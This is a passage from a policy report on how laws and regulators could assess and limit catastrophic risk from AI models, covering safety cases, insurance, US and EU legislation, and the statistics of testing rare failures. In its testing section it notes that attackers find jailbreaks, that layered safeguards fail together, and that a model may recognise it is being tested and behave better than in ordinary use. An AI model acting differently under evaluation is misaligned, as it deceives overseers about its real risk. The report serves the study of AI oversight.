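Supporters can answer that the ban wouldn't cover most AI products, because developers can argue inability for a model that plainly can't help with virology. For other models, refusal lasts only until the evidence improves, and companies that want to sell them have a strong reason to pay for the research. A critic might not give this last point much weight, since Bengio and colleagues themselves don't know whether technical work can solve the underlying problems in time.

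 That uncertainty is a reason for a legislature to decide how long it would tolerate a refusal before it reconsidered the standard.

A legislature could also deliberately choose a weaker standard. It might use the mean for most models and keep the 95th percentile for those whose harm would be irreversible, such as models with published weights. Refusing to approve a model also has drawbacks that depend on what other developers do. OpenAI wants shared standards partly because, without them, more careful companies fall behind less careful ones.

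### Who judges the developer's argument

The developer writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so it will tend to collect favorable evidence. Opacity makes this worse. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI laboratories reveal too little about their tests and safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims or determine who is liable after an accident.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators review a "risk case" alongside each safety case, in which a second team is paid to argue that the model is dangerous. For the example rule, that team might produce evidence of a third group of attackers. They also suggest that auditors keep checking whether the safety case still holds and revoke the certificate if it doesn't. Bengio and colleagues add independent tests, access for outside auditors from the start of development, and liability for developers whose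 safety claims turn out to be false.

Liability is a weak check on false claims under the example rule, because most would be discovered only after an epidemic, when the damages could exceed the company's assets. Audits can catch some false claims earlier, for example by finding that a safeguard doesn't work as described.

Companies' own policies go only part of the way toward making developers carry this burden. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* records that by 2025 some companies asked staff for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels, but the companies' own bodies approved that case. Anthropic's later policy, version 3.0, relies on regular risk reports that the company writes itself. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive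 outside review. Newman and colleagues point out that organisations with a stake in a technology's release have to accept external scrutiny in other fields, and see less and less reason to exempt AI.

An outside judge needs enough expertise to find the weak claim among the six. Bengio and colleagues want to shift the burden to developers partly because governments lack expertise, so their argument works only if checking a safety case takes much less expertise than writing one. That seems likely for test results but less likely for a claim such as the last of the six, where the judge would have to know what a skilled attacker might try that the red team did not.

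### The cost for small developers

A safety case costs roughly the same to write whether the developer is large or small. A 5 million dollar case would add 0.5 per cent to the budget of a company that spends a billion dollars on a model, and 25 per cent to the budget of one that spends 20 million. A strict burden could therefore leave the market to a few large companies, including some that helped propose it.

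Most supporters want to exempt models that are unlikely to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues would exempt small, predictable models and low-risk academic research, and Wasil and colleagues intend their scheme only for high-risk, advanced systems. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers not yet at the frontier, starts with preliminary, low-cost tests and adds more demanding measures only as a developer's models approach dangerous levels of ability.

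These exemptions help small companies with weak models, but a small company with a dangerous model would still face the full cost. It should, because the size of the company does not affect how many people an epidemic would kill. A government worried about competition could pay for part of the testing without relaxing the standard.

### Charging for uncertainty through insurance

Compulsory insurance would let a developer proceed with a doubtful model by paying for the doubt, which is impossible if the regulator refuses every such model. Suppose the law required the developer of the model in the table to carry 100 billion dollars of cover against an epidemic. At the mean estimate of 0.098 points, the insurer expects to pay out 98 million dollars a year. If it fears the estimate is too low and charges according to the 95th percentile, the premium is about 335 million. Narrowing the uncertainty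 to twofold would cut the premium to 100 million, so the developer would have a reason to do the research even if it never had to pass a test.

Insurers lack the data to set such a premium. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose borrowing from the US government's terrorism insurance programme, created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under it, certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Once a year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate their losses from it. The 2026 scenario combined a cyberattack on a large cloud provider with terrorists crashing a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia. Losses in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded 240 billion dollars.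 More than 90 per cent of the relevant insurers respond, and the programme costs 4 to 7 million dollars a year to run.

Carpenter and his co-authors want a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. It would produce estimates of loss for events that have never happened and give insurers practice at thinking about them. An earlier paper on the same idea, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), argues that analysts can't even list the catastrophes that need probabilities, partly because people infer future dangers only from past ones. Writing new scenarios every year would help, and might reveal routes to an epidemic that the formula of attempts and success omits.

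The exercise estimates what an event would cost if it happened, but the example rule already fixes the size of the event. The missing figure is its probability. The proposal would also not make AI insurance compulsory. It is better understood as preparation for pricing the risk than as a way of enforcing a limit on it.

Insurance regulators have had a similar argument about terrorism. Lyon reports in *Modelling the unthinkable* that after the US government required insurers to cover terrorism, a modelling company placed Washington DC in its highest risk category. Lawrence Mirel, the city's chief insurance regulator, complained that such models were inherently unreliable because they used insufficient data to quantify human behaviour. Insurers provided the cover anyway, and a market for it developed. An insurer can work with a bad estimate if it charges enough to survive its errors, which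 gives it an advantage over a regulator that has to defend its decision.

Some proposals would put a price on each developer's risk. Gabriel Weil, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues for replacing auditors chosen by developers with compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest for risking their money if a disaster happens. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on an independent rating of its safety practices. The surcharge would be only as accurate as that rating, which is another proxy for the risk.

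Private insurers may be unwilling to take on the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers withdrawing from AI because they lack data on how often losses occur and how large they are. FDD (2026) warns against copying the terrorism programme for cyber insurance. That programme brought back cover that insurers had stopped selling, whereas the problem in cyber insurance is that one event can hit many policyholders at once. Insurance for widely used AI models probably faces both problems. A contributor to LawAI's blog, who works for a company that helps insure AI, also asks whether insurers will reduce harm or merely shield their customers from liability.

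CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop for catastrophic AI losses that the private market can't absorb. A backstop might be necessary to get any insurance at all, but it would weaken the incentive in the cases that the example rule covers. The government would cover most of the losses from an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, so the private premium would mainly reflect smaller accidents. The government could charge each developer for the backstop according to the risk of its models, but it would then need to estimate that risk.

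## Legal standards that weigh probability without setting a number

Courts regularly hold people responsible for taking unreasonable risks, and they rarely ask for the exact probability of the harm. In a negligence case, a judge or jury decides whether the defendant took the care a reasonable person would have taken, which depends partly on how likely the harm was. A law on AI catastrophe could similarly use a word such as "reasonable", "material" or "acceptable" and leave officials, auditors and courts to work out what it means in each case.

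Two American court decisions explicitly weigh probability without setting a figure. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke away and sank while its attendant was ashore, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for not taking a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that whether merger talks are material to investors depends on how probable the merger is and how much it would matter to the company.

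### Reasonable care

Hand's rule can settle a case even when the probability estimate is poor. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 million dollars a year and the harm is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If a court values each life at 10 million dollars, roughly as US agencies do, the loss is a trillion dollars. The safeguard is then worth its cost if it lowers the yearly probability of the epidemic by more than 0.0005 percentage points. An expert's estimate of 0.05 points could be almost 100 times too high and the safeguard would still be worth its cost.

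Uncertainty about the probability matters much more under this rule when the precaution is expensive, and withholding the model is the most expensive precaution. If a model brings 2 billion dollars of benefits a year, withholding it is worth the cost only if the model adds more than 0.2 points of risk. The model in the earlier insurance example has a median estimate of 0.05 points and a 95th percentile of 0.34, so there is about a 12 per cent chance that it adds more than 0.2. The court would need to know which figure to use, just as a regulator would under the example rule.

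California's SB 1047 would have applied a standard of this kind to AI. Earlier drafts required developers of the largest models to have "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In August 2024 legislators replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care". Under the earlier wording, a developer would have needed grounds for believing that the remaining risk was low. Reasonable care concerns conduct, so a developer that took sensible precautions could have complied even if nobody knew how much risk remained.

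The final text listed factors for a court to consider, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. A court can make that comparison without a probability, but it works badly if the whole industry is careless. Hand also dealt with this problem in 1932, when he found tugboat owners at fault for lacking working radios, although few other owners supplied them. The amendments also confined most penalties for safety failures to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of their use.

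### Foreseeable, material and acceptable risks

SB 53, the California law that followed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to certain kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. This wording excludes far-fetched dangers, but it doesn't settle whether a 0.01% yearly chance of an epidemic is material. The chance probably is material if the word means what it does for mergers, because it amounts to at least ten expected deaths a year, but not if the word means "fairly likely".

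The state's attorney general will rarely have to answer that question. Large developers write their own safety frameworks, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous models. The attorney general can seek penalties if a developer fails to publish its framework, violates it or makes materially false statements about the risk. The definition mostly determines what developers must write about. A developer that honestly and reasonably states a low estimate won't be penalized for it, even if the estimate is wrong.

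New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further than California's SB 53 by forbidding a large developer to release a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To enforce that ban, the state would have had to prove how dangerous the model was. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, and the final text largely follows SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, while California allows 15 days.

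The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Independent experts wrote the accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign. Signatories commit to estimating both probability and severity for each systemic risk, but they can express the estimate in numbers, bands or words. Each signatory sets and justifies its own criteria for whether a risk is acceptable. These are normally tiers of measurable capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory must also allow a safety margin for weak tests and uncertain safeguards, and it can go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

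The European Commission can ask why a company chose its criteria and object if the margin is missing. It would have more trouble proving that a company's tier was too high, because the Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk to compare it with.

### The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, defines acceptable risk. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if they are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to SB 53's and uses the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage.

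The duties depend on the developer's size. Anyone who releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million must also write and follow a safety framework that includes their own risk thresholds. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must hire an independent verification organisation, licensed to judge whether the developer's safeguards reach the acceptable level. The verifier covers both the models the company releases and those it uses only internally.

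An under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan setting out its proposed tests, metrics and methods and how it will keep them up to date. The under secretary could take advice from expert panels, and could grant the licence only if every part of the plan was adequate to ensure that the models reach acceptable levels. A verifier would lose its licence if technological change made its methods obsolete. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified fell short, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored adequate advice.

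The under secretary must also review the rules for developers' frameworks at least once a year, so if a test stopped working, officials could replace it without asking Congress to amend the statute. The under secretary reviews the compute threshold at least every two years but may only raise it, even though better algorithms let smaller models do more.

Verifiers report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If a verifier recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. If a verifier concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.

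A developer that doesn't hire a verifier, refuses it access or fails to file its responses risks a penalty of up to a million dollars a day. The listed penalties don't cover inadequate safeguards. The department might be able to close this gap, because the bill instructs it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Without such a rule, a developer could publish an unfavourable report, with the permitted redactions, and keep selling the model.

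The government could then stop the model only through an emergency order, which requires the secretary of commerce to find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the secretary has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. The penalty for violating an order can be 10 million dollars a day. A court could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful.

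To suspend a model by emergency order, the secretary would have to find that its risk was imminent, but would not have to weigh that risk against the model's benefits. The secretary could therefore suspend a model whose benefits far outweigh its risks. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this means the risk must be present or impending, but the disaster itself could be years away. A developer would probably reply that "imminent" must require something more than "foreseeable and material".

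If the secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the department must apply them and include the result with its finding. If there are no published methods, the secretary doesn't have to produce a technical assessment. This gives a secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish any methods.

### Acting on somebody else's finding

A policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would instead let a government agency act if the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that its models pose a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place. The agency could also act if reports were missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked time or access. It could fine the developer, block further model releases until the developer corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict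 models already in use.

This makes the case easy to prove, because the agency only has to point to a sentence in a report. But the framework doesn't define "significant", and a developer that uses the word about its own model risks a fine. In practice the trigger would depend on the evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

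One of Anthropic's options for preventing regulatory overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. That would avoid a dispute over a government estimate, but it would also prevent the agency from using information that only the government has. In the earlier illustration, a model failed the example rule because it drew in a third group of attackers. If an intelligence service knew about that group and the evaluator didn't, the agency would have to wait for the evaluator to find out.

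The company later proposed a narrower power. In October, The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that the company was circulating a draft bill under which the government could block a model only if there was an imminent risk of harm on the scale described in SB 53 and a judge approved. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The department would then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could do so independently. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

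Replacing "significant" with "imminent" could change which models the government can stop. A model that raises the annual probability of an epidemic by one percentage point causes at least 1,000 expected deaths a year. Most people would call that risk significant, but the epidemic is not imminent in the ordinary sense of the word.

Senators from both parties have discussed a duty of care closer to SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary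 ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. This would put much of the burden on developers if they couldn't release a model without providing the proof, but the duty would be closer to SB 53 if they only had to send more documents.

The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. In September twenty advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards and require independent evaluations. The groups did not specify an acceptable level of risk or how to estimate it.

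A rule can also avoid probability by responding to events. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. The department would have to prove that an incident had happened, which is much easier than proving a probability. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It might well not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, because the break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

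### What the enforcer has to prove, and where each text stands

Existing laws mostly require the enforcer to prove facts about documents and procedures. Bills and proposals that would let the government stop a model come closer to requiring proof of danger.

| Text | What the enforcer would have to prove | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The developer failed to take reasonable care and, for most safety penalties, harm occurred or was imminent | Vetoed in September 2024 |
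| SB 53 | The developer did not publish or follow its framework, failed to report, or misled the public | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, final text | Much the same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer did not properly assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories can rely on the Code to show that they did | Duties began in August 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2026 |
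| FRONTIER Act, verification | The developer did not hire a verifier, give it access or file its responses | Bill in the House, under revision |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Same bill |
| Anthropic's June framework | An assessment found a significant risk, or the developer or evaluator broke the procedure | Company proposal |
| Senate duty of care | Undecided; perhaps that the developer did not take reasonable steps | Talks continuing, no published text |

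Congress is unlikely to pass the FRONTIER Act in its original form. The bill had five original co-sponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026) and eleven by mid-November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote it with Obernolte, now wants to override only the weaker state laws. Politico reported that she may go ahead without him and add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to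 reintroduce it.

On 10 September Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week, but by 29 September the Senate talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in November that he hoped for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Democrats won November's elections and will control both chambers in that Congress.

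### Whether comparing benefits avoids the missing probability

The comparison in the FRONTIER Act replaces a fixed limit with one that depends on the model:

*break-even probability = yearly benefits ÷ harm if the epidemic happens*

Suppose the harm is again valued at a trillion dollars, and the model whose added yearly probability has a mean of 0.098 percentage points, a 95th percentile of 0.34 and a 99th percentile of 0.74 brings benefits of 20 billion dollars a year. The break-even probability is then 2 points, so the model passes even at the 99th percentile. Two verifiers whose estimates differed severalfold would still agree that it passes. This is an advantage over a fixed limit of 0.1 points, which lies in the middle of the range, so the same verifiers could disagree under it.

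If the benefits are 2 billion dollars, the break-even probability is 0.2 points. A verifier that uses the mean would approve the model, but one that uses the 95th percentile would find its safeguards inadequate. The bill doesn't specify which figure to use. The requirement to "ensure" that benefits outweigh risks suggests caution, but a verifier could argue that weighing probability and magnitude means comparing expected values.

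The comparison also allows more risk for more valuable models. A break-even probability of 2 points allows at least 2,000 expected deaths a year, twenty times as many as the example rule. A company with ten times as many customers could justify about ten times the risk, even though an epidemic would kill just as many people, including many who never used the model.

Verifiers would need more information than assessors do under the example rule, which fixes the size of the harm and ignores the benefits. If the average epidemic above the cut-off killed a million people instead of 100,000, the break-even probability would fall tenfold. Verifiers would also have to decide which benefits to count. If customers could get nine tenths of the value from a rival's model, the benefits might be 2 billion dollars instead of 20 billion.

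The bill sets a baseline for risk by excluding information that people can get in a similar form from a public source other than an AI foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse the information its model gives out merely by pointing to a rival's chatbot, which limits the "boiling frog" problem. The bill has no matching rule for benefits, so a verifier could leave out the dangers that exist without AI and still count all the benefits, including those that customers could get elsewhere. This would favour approval.

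Under this test, a developer also has no further duty to reduce the risk once the benefits exceed it. A model with $20 billion of benefits could pass without the $5 million safeguard that Hand's rule would clearly require. A legislature could use both standards, requiring developers to adopt every precaution that is worth its cost and then comparing the remaining risk with the benefits. The first requirement would often need only a rough estimate of the probability, while the second would still depend on the probability in close cases.

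Under the licensing system, a verifier chosen by the developer would supply that probability, using its own method. Gabriel Weil's objection to auditors chosen by developers applies here, and verifiers have less to lose than the insurers he prefers. The bill makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so the main penalty for an estimate that is too low is losing the licence. To revoke a licence because verified models fall short, before any disaster has happened, the under secretary would need a separate judgement of the benefits and risks.

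The under secretary could reduce the differences between verifiers by using the power to set minimum requirements for assessments, such as a value for each life, a standard estimate of the number of attackers and a rule for choosing between the mean and an upper bound. Developers would then get more consistent verdicts, but the regulations would contain most of the numbers that Congress left out of the statute. The under secretary could also order another assessment to check a verifier's findings. If a second verifier worked without seeing the first one's result, officials would learn how much two licensed assessors disagree about the same model.

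## How small a probability testing can demonstrate

Two verifiers who disagree about a model's risk could test the model, but whether this settles the disagreement depends on how small the probability limit is. A few hundred trials without a failure can show that a safeguard fails less than once in a hundred attempts. Showing that it meets a limit ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials. The trials also have to resemble real attacks.

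### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each trial with the same unknown probability p, and one trial doesn't affect another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the tester can rule out any value of p that would have made such a run very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5 per cent, so the highest value that remains is the solution of:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

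Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If n trials produce no failures, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials with no failures, for example, the upper bound is about 1 in 100. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n. The table shows how long testing would take if 20 testers each completed one trial every working day.

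| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for 20 testers with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 600 years |

The bound holds only if the tester fixes the length of the run beforehand and reports the result whatever the outcome. A model that fails exactly as often as the limit allows has a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. If its developer can try five times and submit the best run, the chance of submitting a clean run is about 23 per cent. A regulator would therefore have to make developers register their test runs before starting them.

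Using the rule of three to show directly that a model meets the example rule would take 3,000 years without an epidemic. Running more copies of the model wouldn't shorten that time, because there is only one world in which to observe epidemics.

### What engineers concluded about software

Software engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s, as computers took over the controls of aircraft and industrial plants. The best-known requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a single system would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without one to demonstrate this.

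In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With ten copies running, testers would wait 114,155 years on average to see one failure. They would need about three failures to tell such a system from one ten times worse with reasonable confidence, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli also considered fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last fault that needed fixing would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

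They found one exception, a system that rarely receives an input and that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testers should expect to wait over a million years for a failure in a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives an input a month. An emergency switch that cuts a model off from the internet might qualify, since it would act rarely and engineers could trigger it thousands of times a day.

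Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a period t₀ of perfect running. The chance that the system also gets through a further period t is:

*t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)*

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50 per cent, and the chance of another million is about 0.1 per cent. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million without a failure must get nearly all of that confidence from sources other than the test.

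Cheap computing has made much longer tests possible. A developer running a million copies of a model at once could complete three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that when simulation allows far longer tests, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test set-up is right and whether the program that marks the answers is trustworthy. For a language model, the marker is often another model. If it never recognises a certain type of dangerous answer, even three billion hours without a recorded failure are no evidence that the tested model doesn't give such answers.

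### Attackers don't send random prompts

Test prompts are often not independent. If testers produce 30,000 prompts by rewording 300 basic ideas, and all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, they have effectively run 300 trials. Their upper bound is then 1 in 100, not the 1 in 10,000 they would get by wrongly counting each prompt as a separate trial.

The tests must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to predict it from tests in a different one. Aircraft software has to cope with bad weather and tired pilots, but an AI model also faces attackers who search for its faults. Suppose one random prompt in ten million gets round a model's safeguards. A test with 30,000 random prompts would almost certainly find none that do. An attacker who searches more cleverly may find one and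 publish it, and anyone who copies it will then succeed nearly every time. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Developers often combine several safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its answers and monitoring accounts. If each misses 1 per cent of attacks and the misses are independent, one attack in a million gets past all three. Butler and Finelli examined the same reasoning in software, where separate teams wrote versions of a program and the computer used the majority answer. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. The chance that the system fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100 if they don't.

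In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Attackers look for the hard inputs, so the failures of safeguards on an AI model are probably even further from independent.

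### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini examined other kinds of evidence an engineer might offer, such as a good record with similar products. If a company has used the same method on n products and all of them met their targets, an observer with no other information should estimate the chance that the next one will meet its target as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes that is 11 in 12, which leaves an 8 per cent chance of failure. Ten safe releases by an AI developer would support even less confidence in an eleventh, more capable model.

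Mathematical proof can establish that a program matches its formal description, but the description may not match the world. Nobody has a formal description of "helps to start an epidemic" that a proof could use.

Gradual improvement works well for machinery, because engineers can strengthen the part that broke and test it. With software, a repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time. The same is true when a developer retrains a model after somebody finds a jailbreak, since the old model's failure-free trials don't automatically count as evidence about the new one. Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated average time between failures at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th.

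Combining different kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one kind alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expected this to certify only "slightly higher levels" of dependability. They suggested designing the system around the computer so that safety doesn't depend on the computer being extremely reliable. Aviation's software rules instead called for good practice without stating a failure rate.

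Other writers have cited Littlewood and Strigini's paper for a fixed limit on what testing can demonstrate, often a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per use. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied having set one, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how confident the decision-maker needs to be. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini also suggested that some systems could start with less demanding requirements, provided that the authorities treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk and don't overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

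### The chance that the argument is wrong

Where tests run out, somebody has to argue that the probability is small, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's estimate is really the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

*P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)*

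Suppose a report puts the probability at one in a million, there is a 1 per cent chance that its argument is flawed, and a catastrophe would be 1 per cent likely if it were:

*0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001*

The total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake, so the total would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a billion.

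Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that serious mistakes are fairly common. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong 1 to 2 per cent of the time. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction.

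The main example is a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. A study behind its safety report put the risk of a disaster that would destroy the Earth below two in a billion a year. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. The study treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion, so the mistake was harmless. But the study's argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 0.3 per cent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the safety of a later collider, at CERN, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake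 in the reasoning.

Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is extremely close to zero, a flaw in it is more likely to mean that the danger is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. They acknowledge that flaws matter much less when the estimate is large, since a small chance of error might change 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent.

The calculation for the six-part safety case used the same logic, which makes very strict limits hard to meet with any single argument. Wasil and colleagues gave an illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the safety case is flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 1 in 5,000 to meet that limit, even if a sound case would mean no risk. The developer would need another argument to show that this probability is so low, and Ord and colleagues consider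 it the hardest to estimate. Under the example rule's limit of 1 in 1,000, it would only have to be below 1 in 50.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both fail is 0.25 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe if both fail has to be below only 1 in 250. Physicists made two such arguments for the safety of the CERN collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate immediately, and that if dangerous ones could exist, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Two arguments about an AI model could easily fail together if both rely on the same red team.

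### Estimating outputs that nobody has seen

Some researchers try to estimate how often a model produces a bad output without waiting for it to happen. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to predict how often very small models would choose a particular word or word fragment. They ran each model about four billion times on each type of input to measure the true probabilities, then picked outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

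One approach, importance sampling, tests the inputs most likely to cause the output and then corrects for how much more often it tested them. If a type of prompt makes up one in a million ordinary prompts but half of the test set, each failure on it counts as two millionths of a failure. The other approach doesn't require observing a failure. It fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model just before the model chooses a word, then calculates how often they would lead to the rare output. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But it depends on finding inputs that cause the failure, which could be very hard if a model misbehaves only after an obscure trigger.

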